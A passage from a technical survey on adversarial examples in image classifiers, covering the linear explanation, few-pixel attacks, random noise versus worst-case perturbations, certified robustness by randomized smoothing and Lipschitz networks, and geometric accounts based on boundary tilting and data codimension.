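| Independent noise, with evidence as strong as before | Rises | Constant |
| Independent noise, with evidence per coordinate shrinking as 1/√n | Constant | Shrinks as 1/√n |
| Copies of existing coordinates | Constant | Constant |
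| Content to which the classifier gives zero weight | Constant | Constant |

The linear explanation is correct when each coordinate carries less evidence as the dimension grows. The classifier then reaches its accuracy by adding up many weak clues, and a small change to each coordinate can reverse all of them. The two round clouds of the previous section are an example, because the classifier's accuracy stayed the same as the dimension grew while the change needed in each coordinate shrank.

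Tanay and Griffin's examples belong to the other cases. In the half-noise images, any single pixel on the right is enough to identify the class, so there are no faint clues to reverse. Enlarging a digit mostly copies information already in the small version. If the enlargement had added thousands of new faint clues at the same accuracy, the Euclidean distance would have stayed near 4.6 and the change per pixel would have fallen about sevenfold.

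Enlarged digits are therefore a poor guide to photographs, where higher resolution adds real detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, so that the subject stayed the same. They attacked neural networks of various designs, including some built for robustness. The distortion needed for a fixed success rate fell steadily as the resolution rose. They regarded an earlier experiment that enlarged small images by repeating each pixel in a block as inconclusive, because its setting was too simple.

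This result favours Goodfellow and colleagues' view of the effect of dimension, but it doesn't establish their mechanism. The networks were not linear, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Comparing the classifier with the true labelling

An adversarial example crosses the classifier's decision boundary while its true label stays the same. In the half-noise images, the classifier's boundary coincides with the true one, so crossing it also changes the true label.

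Petersen and Zech prove a condition under which adversarial examples exist when the true labelling also has a flat boundary. For an input that the classifier labels correctly, let r be its distance to the classifier's boundary, R its distance to the true boundary, and θ the angle between the two weight vectors. The shortest path to the classifier's boundary has length r and runs along the classifier's weight vector. Moving along this path brings the input closer to the true boundary by at most r|cos θ|. If R is greater than r|cos θ|, a step slightly longer than r in the same direction changes the prediction but not the true label. Since |cos θ| is at most 1, an adversarial example always exists when the input is farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary.

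An adversarial example can exist even when the true margin is smaller than the classifier's. In the example with w = (3, 4), the classifier's margin at (3, 4) is 4. Suppose the true label depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive. The true margin is then 3, and cos θ is 3/5. The shortest path to the classifier's boundary has length 4 and ends at (0.6, 0.8), which is only 4 × 3/5 = 2.4 closer to the true boundary. The first coordinate is still positive there, so a slightly longer step gives an adversarial example.

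This condition doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which agrees with the view in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* that adversarial examples depend on where the boundary lies. But the condition doesn't guarantee a small change. In this example, a step of 4 is longer than the true margin and too large to be imperceptible. The number of dimensions can still matter by making r small compared with the length of the input.

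Vilucchio and colleagues studied a stricter kind of attack, in which the perturbation must leave the true score unchanged rather than only preserve its sign. The perturbation must therefore run parallel to the true boundary. For the Euclidean norm, the distance to the classifier's boundary along such a route is r/sin θ. In the same example, this is 4/0.8 = 5, and the route goes straight down from (3, 4) to (3, −1).

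They then calculated how often such attacks succeed when the inputs have a typical length of 1 and form a single round Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary. A classifier whose weight vector has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one is off by an angle of about 8°. If the direction of that error is random, their formula implies that a change of Euclidean length 0.1 that leaves the true score unchanged can flip the prediction for about 11% of inputs in 100 dimensions, 57% in 3,072 and practically all in 150,528. For any fixed limit on the size of the change, the share approaches 100% as the dimension grows, unless the two weight vectors are perfectly aligned.

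These percentages depend on the shape of the cloud. It has no gap between the classes, and its coordinates are independent, so the terms of the score mostly cancel and a typical input's distance from the boundary is very small compared with its length. These conditions favour the linear explanation. Vilucchio and colleagues note that classifiers with few nonzero weights can behave differently, because the result then depends on how many of those weights fall on coordinates that don't affect the true label.

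Tanay and Griffin used a much more demanding test. They reflected every image through the classifier's boundary and counted the classifier as free of adversarial examples only if the reflected images of each class were exactly the images of the other. The classifier for the half-noise images passes, because reflection turns a black half white and leaves the noise alone. For any pair of classes, the only hyperplane that can pass is the one halfway between the two class averages and perpendicular to the line joining them. For most real classes, that one fails too. The test ignores the size of the change, so a reflected image can count as adversarial even if anyone would notice how it differs from the original.

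Tanay and Griffin also objected to the digits experiment, partly because of the size of the perturbations. Those that made linear classifiers misclassify MNIST digits were plainly visible, and they thought the pattern looked like a faint 3 minus a faint 7, though Goodfellow and colleagues had said that people would not readily connect it with those digits. The perturbation for GoogLeNet was invisible and resembled fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the weakness of linear digit classifiers doesn't explain the weakness of deep networks, and proposed instead that training tilts the boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary.

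Petersen and Zech show when the flat case carries over to a network. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The score of such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. Inside one region, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score difference divided by the length of its gradient, just as for a hyperplane. If that distance is shorter than both the true margin and the distance to the edge of the region, an adversarial example exists. The argument fails when the edge of the region is closer than the calculated boundary, because the gradient changes at the edge.

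### Changing only a few coordinates

The linear explanation concerns tiny changes to every coordinate. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) instead considers perturbations that change very few coordinates but may change them by any amount. It also sets the harder goal of reaching a chosen label rather than any wrong one.

They began with 20 hyperplanes that cut the input space into about a million cells. Each hyperplane gives an input a score, and the signs of the 20 scores identify the input's cell. Changing one coordinate by c adds c times that coordinate's weight to each score, with a different weight for each hyperplane. When c is large enough, these additions outweigh the original scores, and the signs of the weights decide the cell. Reaching a particular cell this way requires a coordinate whose 20 weights have the right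 signs. Random weights have 2²⁰ possible sign patterns, so a suitable coordinate is likely to exist only if there are more than about a million to choose from.

Mixing two coordinates in different proportions reaches far more cells, because each pair produces 40 sign patterns and n coordinates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By a rough count, most cells should come within reach when n is about √(2²⁰/20) ≈ 230. In a simulation with 250 coordinates, pairs covered about 35% of the patterns, and coverage rose quickly towards 100% as n increased. Shamir and colleagues could not prove the estimate because pairs that share a coordinate produce overlapping patterns.

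For a ReLU network with m labels (m here is a count, not the average weight), they argued that changing about m coordinates should be enough. Their method takes an image of one class and any image of the target class, and records how the m scores change along the straight line from the first to the second. It then tries to reproduce those changes by adjusting only m coordinates of the first image. Within each linear region, this means solving m equations in m unknowns, which normally have a solution. The method adjusts the same coordinates at every step, so their number stays fixed, although the total change to each can become very large. One extra coordinate helps the method cross from one linear region to the next.

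They tried this on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. The method found no solution with 10 pixels. With 11 of the 784 pixels, many runs failed, but others got the network to classify a 7 as any other digit. In one case, the network's ten scores for the altered 7 matched, to two decimal places, its scores for an image it labelled 3.

Ilyas and colleagues objected that the result ignores both the distance to the boundary along these directions and the limits on pixel values. The single-coordinate formula implies that, with 3,072 equal weights and a margin of 1, changing 11 coordinates would require moving each by about 5, which is five times the full brightness range. At least 56 coordinates would have to change to keep the image valid. If the margin were 0.1, as few as 6 might be enough. Small margins can therefore make few-coordinate attacks possible on real images, and Shamir and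 colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one pixel altered a network's prediction for most CIFAR-10 test images. But the number of coordinates alone does not indicate the margin.

Shamir and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis allows unlimited values and does not apply directly to images. They left open the trade-off between the number of changed coordinates and the size of each change. They also predicted that adversarial training would not remove few-coordinate examples, since it changes neither the number of labels nor the piecewise linear form of the network. That may be true when values are unlimited, but it does not account for how adversarial training changes the distance to the decision boundary. The two CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier both have ten labels, so the few-coordinate argument gives the same count of about 11 changed coordinates for each. Yet a Euclidean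 change of 0.5 left the ordinary network with no correct predictions, while the adversarially trained one still labelled most of the images correctly.

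## Random changes compared with worst-case changes

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested random noise and deliberately chosen perturbations on images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, as large as the whole range from blank paper to full ink, left 51% of the digits correctly classified. Chosen perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel left none correctly classified. Over 784 pixels, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 28 and the chosen perturbations about 1.7, so the noise was about 16 times as long but caused about half as many errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, still longer than the chosen perturbations, caused no errors in two small networks, and at 0.3 it caused errors on 4% to 5% of the digits.

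### The √n gap

As the two-cloud example showed, only the part of a step along the weight vector w changes an input's distance to a hyperplane, and for a random step this part is typically 1/√n of the length. The squared cosines between a random direction and n perpendicular axes, one of them along w, add up to 1, and because all the axes are equivalent, each squared cosine averages 1/n. A random step must therefore be about r√n long to typically shift the input by the margin r, while a step along w needs only length r.

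For the two clouds, with 3,072 coordinates and a margin of 3σ, this length is 166σ, about twice the distance between typical points of opposite classes. Even a random step that long changes the label only about 16% of the time, because half of all random steps lead away from the boundary and most of the others don't reach it.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate also has standard deviation s along w, so its chance of crossing is Φ(−r/s), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. In 3,072 dimensions:

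| Noise per coordinate, s | Length of the noise | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of the margin | 14 margins | 0.003% |
| 1/3 of the margin | 18 margins | 0.13% |
| 1/2 of the margin | 28 margins | 2.3% |
| 1 margin | 55 margins | 16% |
| 2 margins | 111 margins | 31% |

For the digits, a flat boundary 1.7 away and noise with s = 1 would give an error rate of about 5%, far below the 49% that Szegedy and colleagues measured. Some digits lie closer to the boundary than average, and noise can push a digit towards any of nine wrong labels. Noise of length 28 also reaches well beyond the region where a network's boundary might be roughly flat. The √n gap explains why noise is so much less harmful than an attack, but the flat formula can underestimate the errors that noise causes.

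### A worst-case search in a few random directions

An attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions, but can pick the best combination, falls between random noise and a full worst-case attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out in *Robustness of classifiers* how far this attacker must move an input to cross the decision boundary.

For a flat boundary, the best direction is the projection of w onto the m-dimensional subspace that the directions span. By the argument about squared cosines, this projection keeps about m/n of the squared length of w, so the shortest crossing within the subspace is about r√(n/m) long. This length falls from about r√n when m = 1, which is the √n gap, to the margin r when m = n.

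The square root helps the attacker because it keeps the crossing at only 10 times the margin even when m is 1% of n. In the two-cloud example, a search over 31 random directions finds the boundary about 30σ away, compared with 166σ for a typical single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a classifier with small margins is also vulnerable to changes that are almost entirely random and only slightly adversarial.

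Their theorem bounds the error in this approximation. For a single hyperplane and at least 250 random directions, the distance is between 0.90 and 1.13 times r√(n/m) with a probability of at least 90%. For one direction, the corresponding range is 0.31 to 33 times r√n. Some of this width is unavoidable because a single random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. The constants do not depend on n.

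A curved boundary can bend towards the input or away from it before the perturbation arrives. To measure the bending, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary between two labels, on either side, without letting the ball cross it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so it is 0 for a hyperplane. Their theorem extends to curved boundaries if

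κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/n),

where ζ₂ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. A rough calculation shows where m/n comes from. At a sideways distance of r√(n/m), a surface with radius of curvature R has bent away from its tangent plane by about r²n/(2mR). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rn/(2m).

The condition is strict. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 coordinates and a search over 1% as many directions, the smallest ball must have a radius at least about 550 times the margin. For one random direction, the theorem's constants raise the required radius to hundreds of millions of times the margin. When the condition holds for every label whose boundary is close enough to matter, the distance still follows r√(n/m), but the lower limit is multiplied by 0.875 and the upper limit by 1.45.

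Fawzi and colleagues then measured the distances on 1,000 images for each of four networks. This table gives the average ratio of the distance within the random subspace to the full margin, divided by √(n/m), so that a perfect prediction would be 1:

| Network | m = n/4 | m = n/16 | m = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
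| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The averages are very close to the prediction, though individual images vary. At m = n/100, the standard deviation is 0.06 to 0.08 for the ImageNet networks and 0.34 for MNIST, where m is only about eight. Both distances come from approximate searches, so each is an upper bound. The agreement suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat at these scales, but it does not verify the curvature condition, which Fawzi and colleagues found too difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

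They also tried a subspace that was not fully random. It was spanned by copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and rescaled at random, and had about one dimension for every 228 coordinates. For a subspace of this size, the formula predicts a crossing at 15 margins. A combination of these words changed the network's label, and the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

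### Predicting the nearest error from noise

If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise reveals the margin. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the crossing formula around. Let σ now stand for the standard deviation of the added noise, and μ for the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong. If the errors fill the far side of a hyperplane, then μ = Φ(−r/σ), so the nearest error is at a distance of

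r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for error rates below one half.

If a classifier gets 1% of an input's noisy copies wrong when the noise has σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the input, closer than the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, it is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of these heavily altered copies and still fail after a change of 0.23.

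The formula also shows that cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. A distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million.

Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some were trained in the ordinary way, some with added noise and, for CIFAR-10 only, one adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the result back within the size limit. Most images lay close to the straight line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than expected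 from the networks' performance in noise, so no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

Individual images can depart from the pattern. The classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies (σ = 0.08) of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label needed a change of only 0.024 to produce "indri", a kind of lemur. A prediction based on one common error can therefore miss a much closer boundary with another label.

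An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern. It withstood small perturbations much better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attributed to a failure of the flat approximation. The error rate in noise is therefore a useful check on a claimed defence, but not a substitute for testing it with attacks. Several published defences that had only disrupted the gradients used by attacks, without making errors harder to reach, also showed no improvement in noise.

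For the noisy copies, Ford and colleagues did not need to assume that the boundary is flat. A theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The theorem does not guarantee this for the original image, because the image is at the centre of the noise, far from almost all of the copies.

### Why noise tests can miss a nearby boundary

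A tester who does not know the margin might try to discover it by adding noise and waiting for the label to change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that this is hopeless for a flat boundary in high dimensions. If the boundary is ε away and the tester draws perturbations evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance that one of them crosses is at most

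½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 1 in 10 million when the ball's radius is ten times the margin, and about 3 in 10^28 when it is five times the margin.

A classifier can be highly accurate and appear stable under random changes even when points throughout the data lie close to its boundary. In the simplest model of Sutton and colleagues, each class fills a ball of radius 1. The centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but in high dimensions almost all of each ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre parallel to the boundary. With ε = 0.1, 3,072 dimensions and points spread evenly through the balls, the bounds give an error rate of at most 1 in 10 million, and all but about 1 in 10 million points are within 0.2 of the boundary. A random perturbation of length up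 to 0.5 causes an error at most 0.1% of the time.

The result depends on the gap between the typical point and the boundary. A small but fixed margin hides the weakness from random tests. Sutton and colleagues changed the model to two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. In n dimensions, typical points in this model are about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random perturbation of fixed length moves them toward or away from it by an amount also proportional to 1/√n. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so random noise exposes the weakness in any number of dimensions. About 15% of perturbations drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 change the label.

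Real networks showed the same contrast in a milder form. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, attacked each test image, and then applied 2,000 random perturbations to every image on which the attack had worked. In the median results over a set of class pairs, the networks were 95.8% accurate and the attack succeeded on about 90% of the images they got right. The table gives the share of these vulnerable images that at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations also changed:

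| Radius of the random perturbations | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

For two large ImageNet networks, the figure at ten times was 2.5% and 1.4%.

These rates are low for such large changes, but far above what the theorem allows. At ten times the margin, the chance of any crossing in 2,000 draws should be at most about 0.02%. The most likely reason is that the attack overestimated the margins. It searched only along the gradient at each starting image, and the boundary may have been closer in another direction. If the true margins were about 63% of the attack's estimates, a flat boundary would produce the measured 40%. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

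Evidence is mixed on whether training with noise makes classifiers less vulnerable to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it did little to reduce this vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness, smaller than the gain from adversarial training. Their noise-trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images at σ = 0.15 but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. By the half-space formula, this 22.5% error rate implies that the boundary is close to many test images.

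### Turning noise into a guarantee

Adding noise as part of a classifier can guarantee robustness to small worst-case changes. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of an input, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each, and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise.

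Suppose there are two labels and the base classifier gives the winning one to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. No Euclidean perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius R is 1.16. For more labels, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

The proof considers the base classifier whose vote is easiest to overturn. A perturbation moves the centre of the noise cloud, and the share of copies with the winning label may fall. Among all base classifiers that start with a share of p, the share falls fastest for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. After a move of length t, its share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier that starts with a share of p keeps at least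 this much, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the network's shape, depth or curvature.

No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier, because its boundary might be flat. If it is, smoothing changes no labels and R equals the true margin.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how close the base classifier's nearest error is, and their estimate can fail when the boundary is not flat. Cohen and colleagues use it to guarantee that the vote is stable. A rare error of the base classifier close to the image does not change the vote if the other copies outvote it.

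That distinction also partly answers an objection from Sutton and colleagues, who argued that methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples to detect attacks or certify against them, because almost none of the samples would cross the boundary. Finding the base classifier's rare errors does take that many samples. Certifying a smoothed classifier only requires establishing that the most common prediction has a high enough share of the samples, which doesn't depend on finding those errors.

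The cost returns when the desired radius is large compared with σ. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.993%, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ extends the radius without more samples, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet, training the base classifier on noisy photographs:

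| Euclidean radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to the stated radius. The √n gap appears in these figures too. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194 in an ImageNet photograph, but the guarantee in the second row extends only to a radius of 1.

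The guarantee covers changes up to a given Euclidean length, so it offers little protection against small changes to every value at once. In an ImageNet photograph, a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only a third of a brightness step. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 max-norm limit of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74. The guarantee is also statistical. In most of these experiments, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood.

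When classifying an image, the program can also abstain if the vote is too close. One of the ImageNet classifiers abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force more abstentions by changing an image, even within the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make the base classifier used in smoothing more accurate on noisy images and to reduce the number of samples needed. One approach puts a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier, so that the classifier receives cleaned-up images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary photographs.

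*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on MNIST, with σ = 0.25, plain randomized smoothing certifies 69.0% of digits at a radius of 0.75. A pretrained diffusion denoiser raises this to 90.2%, and SmoothMix, a training method for the base classifier, reaches 96.9%. At a radius of 1, which is 4σ, all three figures drop to zero, because even a unanimous vote of the available samples can't certify that radius.

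The sampling is still slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, and a calibration step converts its predictions into radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast.

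The main alternative avoids sampling by limiting how fast the scores can change. If f has a Lipschitz bound K, meaning it changes by at most K per unit of Euclidean distance, then no input closer to x than |f(x)|/K can have a different label. For a linear classifier, K is the length of the weight vector, and |f(x)|/K is the exact margin. For an ordinary deep network, the known bounds on K are usually so large that the guaranteed radius is tiny, so researchers design networks in which each layer provably never increases distances. A single run of such a network gives both the label and a certificate free of sampling error.

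The largest networks of this kind come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, who scaled the design to two billion parameters on ImageNet:

| Images | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

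At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier network of this type in their comparison had certified 14.2% of images. The 2019 smoothed classifier still did better, certifying 37% of a 500-image sample, though its guarantee is statistical and certification took 110 seconds per image. Brau and colleagues add that standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no Lipschitz bound, and that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

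The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier kept 65.4% accuracy under attacks of Euclidean length up to 0.5. That figure is an upper bound because stronger attacks could lower it, while the 55.8% that Hu and colleagues certify at 0.42 is a lower bound that holds against every attack within that radius.

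## When the data fill only a few directions

A training set constrains a classifier only near its own points. Images vary strongly in relatively few directions. Along the thousands of others, the boundary can be close to every image while the classifier still labels them all correctly. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from these low-variance directions, but they disagree about the boundary's shape there and why it is so close to the images.

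### A sheet of points and a tilting plane

Suppose the data lie on a flat, horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with one class on the left half, the other on the right, and a vertical plane between them. The sheet is a data manifold, the flat or curved surface on or near which the data lie. Its intrinsic dimension is two because its points vary in two independent directions, and its codimension is one because one direction is left over. In general, a k-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space has codimension n − k.

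The plane can tilt about the line where it cuts the sheet. Because that line does not move, every point of the sheet keeps its label at any tilt below 90°, but the margins shrink. A point 1 unit from the line has a margin of cos θ at a tilt of θ, which is 0.5 at 60°, 0.16 at 81° and 0.017 at 89°. At 81°, the shortest path from that point to the plane moves 0.155 units perpendicular to the sheet and only 0.024 along it. A change along the sheet is called on-manifold, and a change perpendicular to it is called off-manifold.

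Image data have a very large codimension, whether one measures their intrinsic dimension or counts the flat directions they span. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at between 9 and 32. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) needed 216 perpendicular directions to capture 95% of the variance. Both results can hold because a curved surface can span more directions than its intrinsic dimension, just as a circle is one-dimensional but spans the two directions of a plane. Even by the larger figure, 2,856 of the 3,072 directions together hold only 5% of the variance.

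### Boundary tilting

Real data have some thickness, so a tilt does relabel a few points. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for a Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary, with variance v across the upright boundary and a much smaller variance u in the thin direction. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ relabels a share

(1/π) × [arctan(√(u/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(u/v) tan θ₁)].

With v = 1 and u = 10⁻⁶, going from 10% to 90% of a right angle relabels only 0.2% of the data. The other rows of this table extend their calculation to steeper tilts, and the last column adds the root-mean-square distance to the boundary, which starts at 0.99:

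| Final tilt | Share relabelled | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a right angle (81°) | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 99% (89.1°) | 2.0% | 0.016 |
| 99.9% (89.91°) | 18% | 0.0019 |

A classifier's boundary can therefore move about 60 times closer to the data while changing only one label in 50. If there were a gap between the classes, even fewer labels would change, because most of the relabelled points started close to the boundary.

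Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt of a real linear classifier by comparing it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the closer class average. The angle between the two weight vectors is the deviation angle, δ. If the classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between the class averages, its distance from each average is half the gap between the averages times cos δ. Tanay and Griffin treated the nearest-centroid boundary as the least vulnerable one and used δ to measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples. They argued that if the data have directions of low variance, any boundary has a tilted counterpart with almost the same accuracy and a δ as close to 90° as one likes.

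Training does not always tilt the boundary, even when the data allow it. Tanay and Griffin tested this with support vector machines, which balance keeping the weight vector short against making few training errors. Strong regularisation favours a short vector. They returned to the images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error rate below 2.5%. With regularisation, the deviation angle was about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and the angle rose to 87°. If the boundary still passed near the midpoint, a typical clean image was about 1.7 from the boundary instead of 35. The perturbations became faint, fine-grained noise, like the perturbations that fool deep networks, even though the classifier was linear.

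They tried seven levels of regularisation on handwritten 3s and 7s. The deviation angle rose from about 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest, while the test error was lowest at an intermediate level. They also sorted the directions perpendicular to the line between the class averages by variance. Under strong or moderate regularisation, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to this line lay mostly in high-variance directions. Once the classifier began to overfit, this part shifted into low-variance directions, but it never entered the directions in which the digits did not vary at all, since there is nothing to overfit there.

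Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. But when they rescaled every pixel to equal variance before training, the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, while the deviation angle was about 86°. This complicates the overfitting explanation, because it shows that a steep tilt can come with good test accuracy. Choosing the regularisation that gives the best accuracy therefore does not always prevent a steep tilt.

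A classifier can also be vulnerable because it uses low-variance directions too little. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, illustrate this with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak varies little but separates all the birds from all the insects, so the boundary with the largest margin depends on it. Gradient descent learns the beak feature slowly because the high-variance direction requires small steps, which make little progress in the low-variance direction. It can reach a boundary that classifies every animal correctly but passes close to many of them.

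They proved the difference in speed for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In a two-dimensional test, a neural network had perfect training and test accuracy after 100 passes through the data, but its boundary kept moving to a safer position long afterwards. Longer training and second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature of the loss, greatly improved robustness in their experiments. Longer training would normally make overfitting worse, so this improvement is hard to reconcile with overfitting as the general cause.

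### The argument from codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of the space around a data manifold a training set can cover. To withstand every perturbation up to size ε, a classifier must be correct at all points within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has far fewer. Adversarial training trains the classifier on balls of radius ε around the training points, and these balls can cover the whole manifold while filling almost none of the tube.

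Suppose the training points on a flat two-dimensional sheet form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. The bound of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then simplifies to π/n in n dimensions, so the balls fill at most 3% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. For a 20-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, the bound is about 1 in 10^20. The balls fill so little of the tube because, in high codimension, almost all of its volume lies near its outer surface, at a distance of nearly ε from the sheet. A ball reaches that far only directly above or below its training point, so the balls leave the space above the gaps between training points uncovered.

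A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, handles this space well. Moving a point straight off a flat sheet adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point on that sheet, so the same training point stays closest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for two parallel k-dimensional sheets, a method that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour method, or at least about 1,000 times as many when k = 20.

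The volume argument shows where correct classification isn't guaranteed, but a network might still classify those points correctly. Experiments therefore tested networks on two artificial datasets, increasing the codimension while keeping the data dense. One dataset consisted of two concentric circles and the other of two parallel planes. On the circles, ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose. On the planes, so did adversarially trained networks, even for perturbations smaller than those used in training. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 improved robustness, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points was still more robust.

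They also measured the direction of the perturbations on the circles. The last column below gives the share of random vectors that would pass the same test:

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random vectors within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

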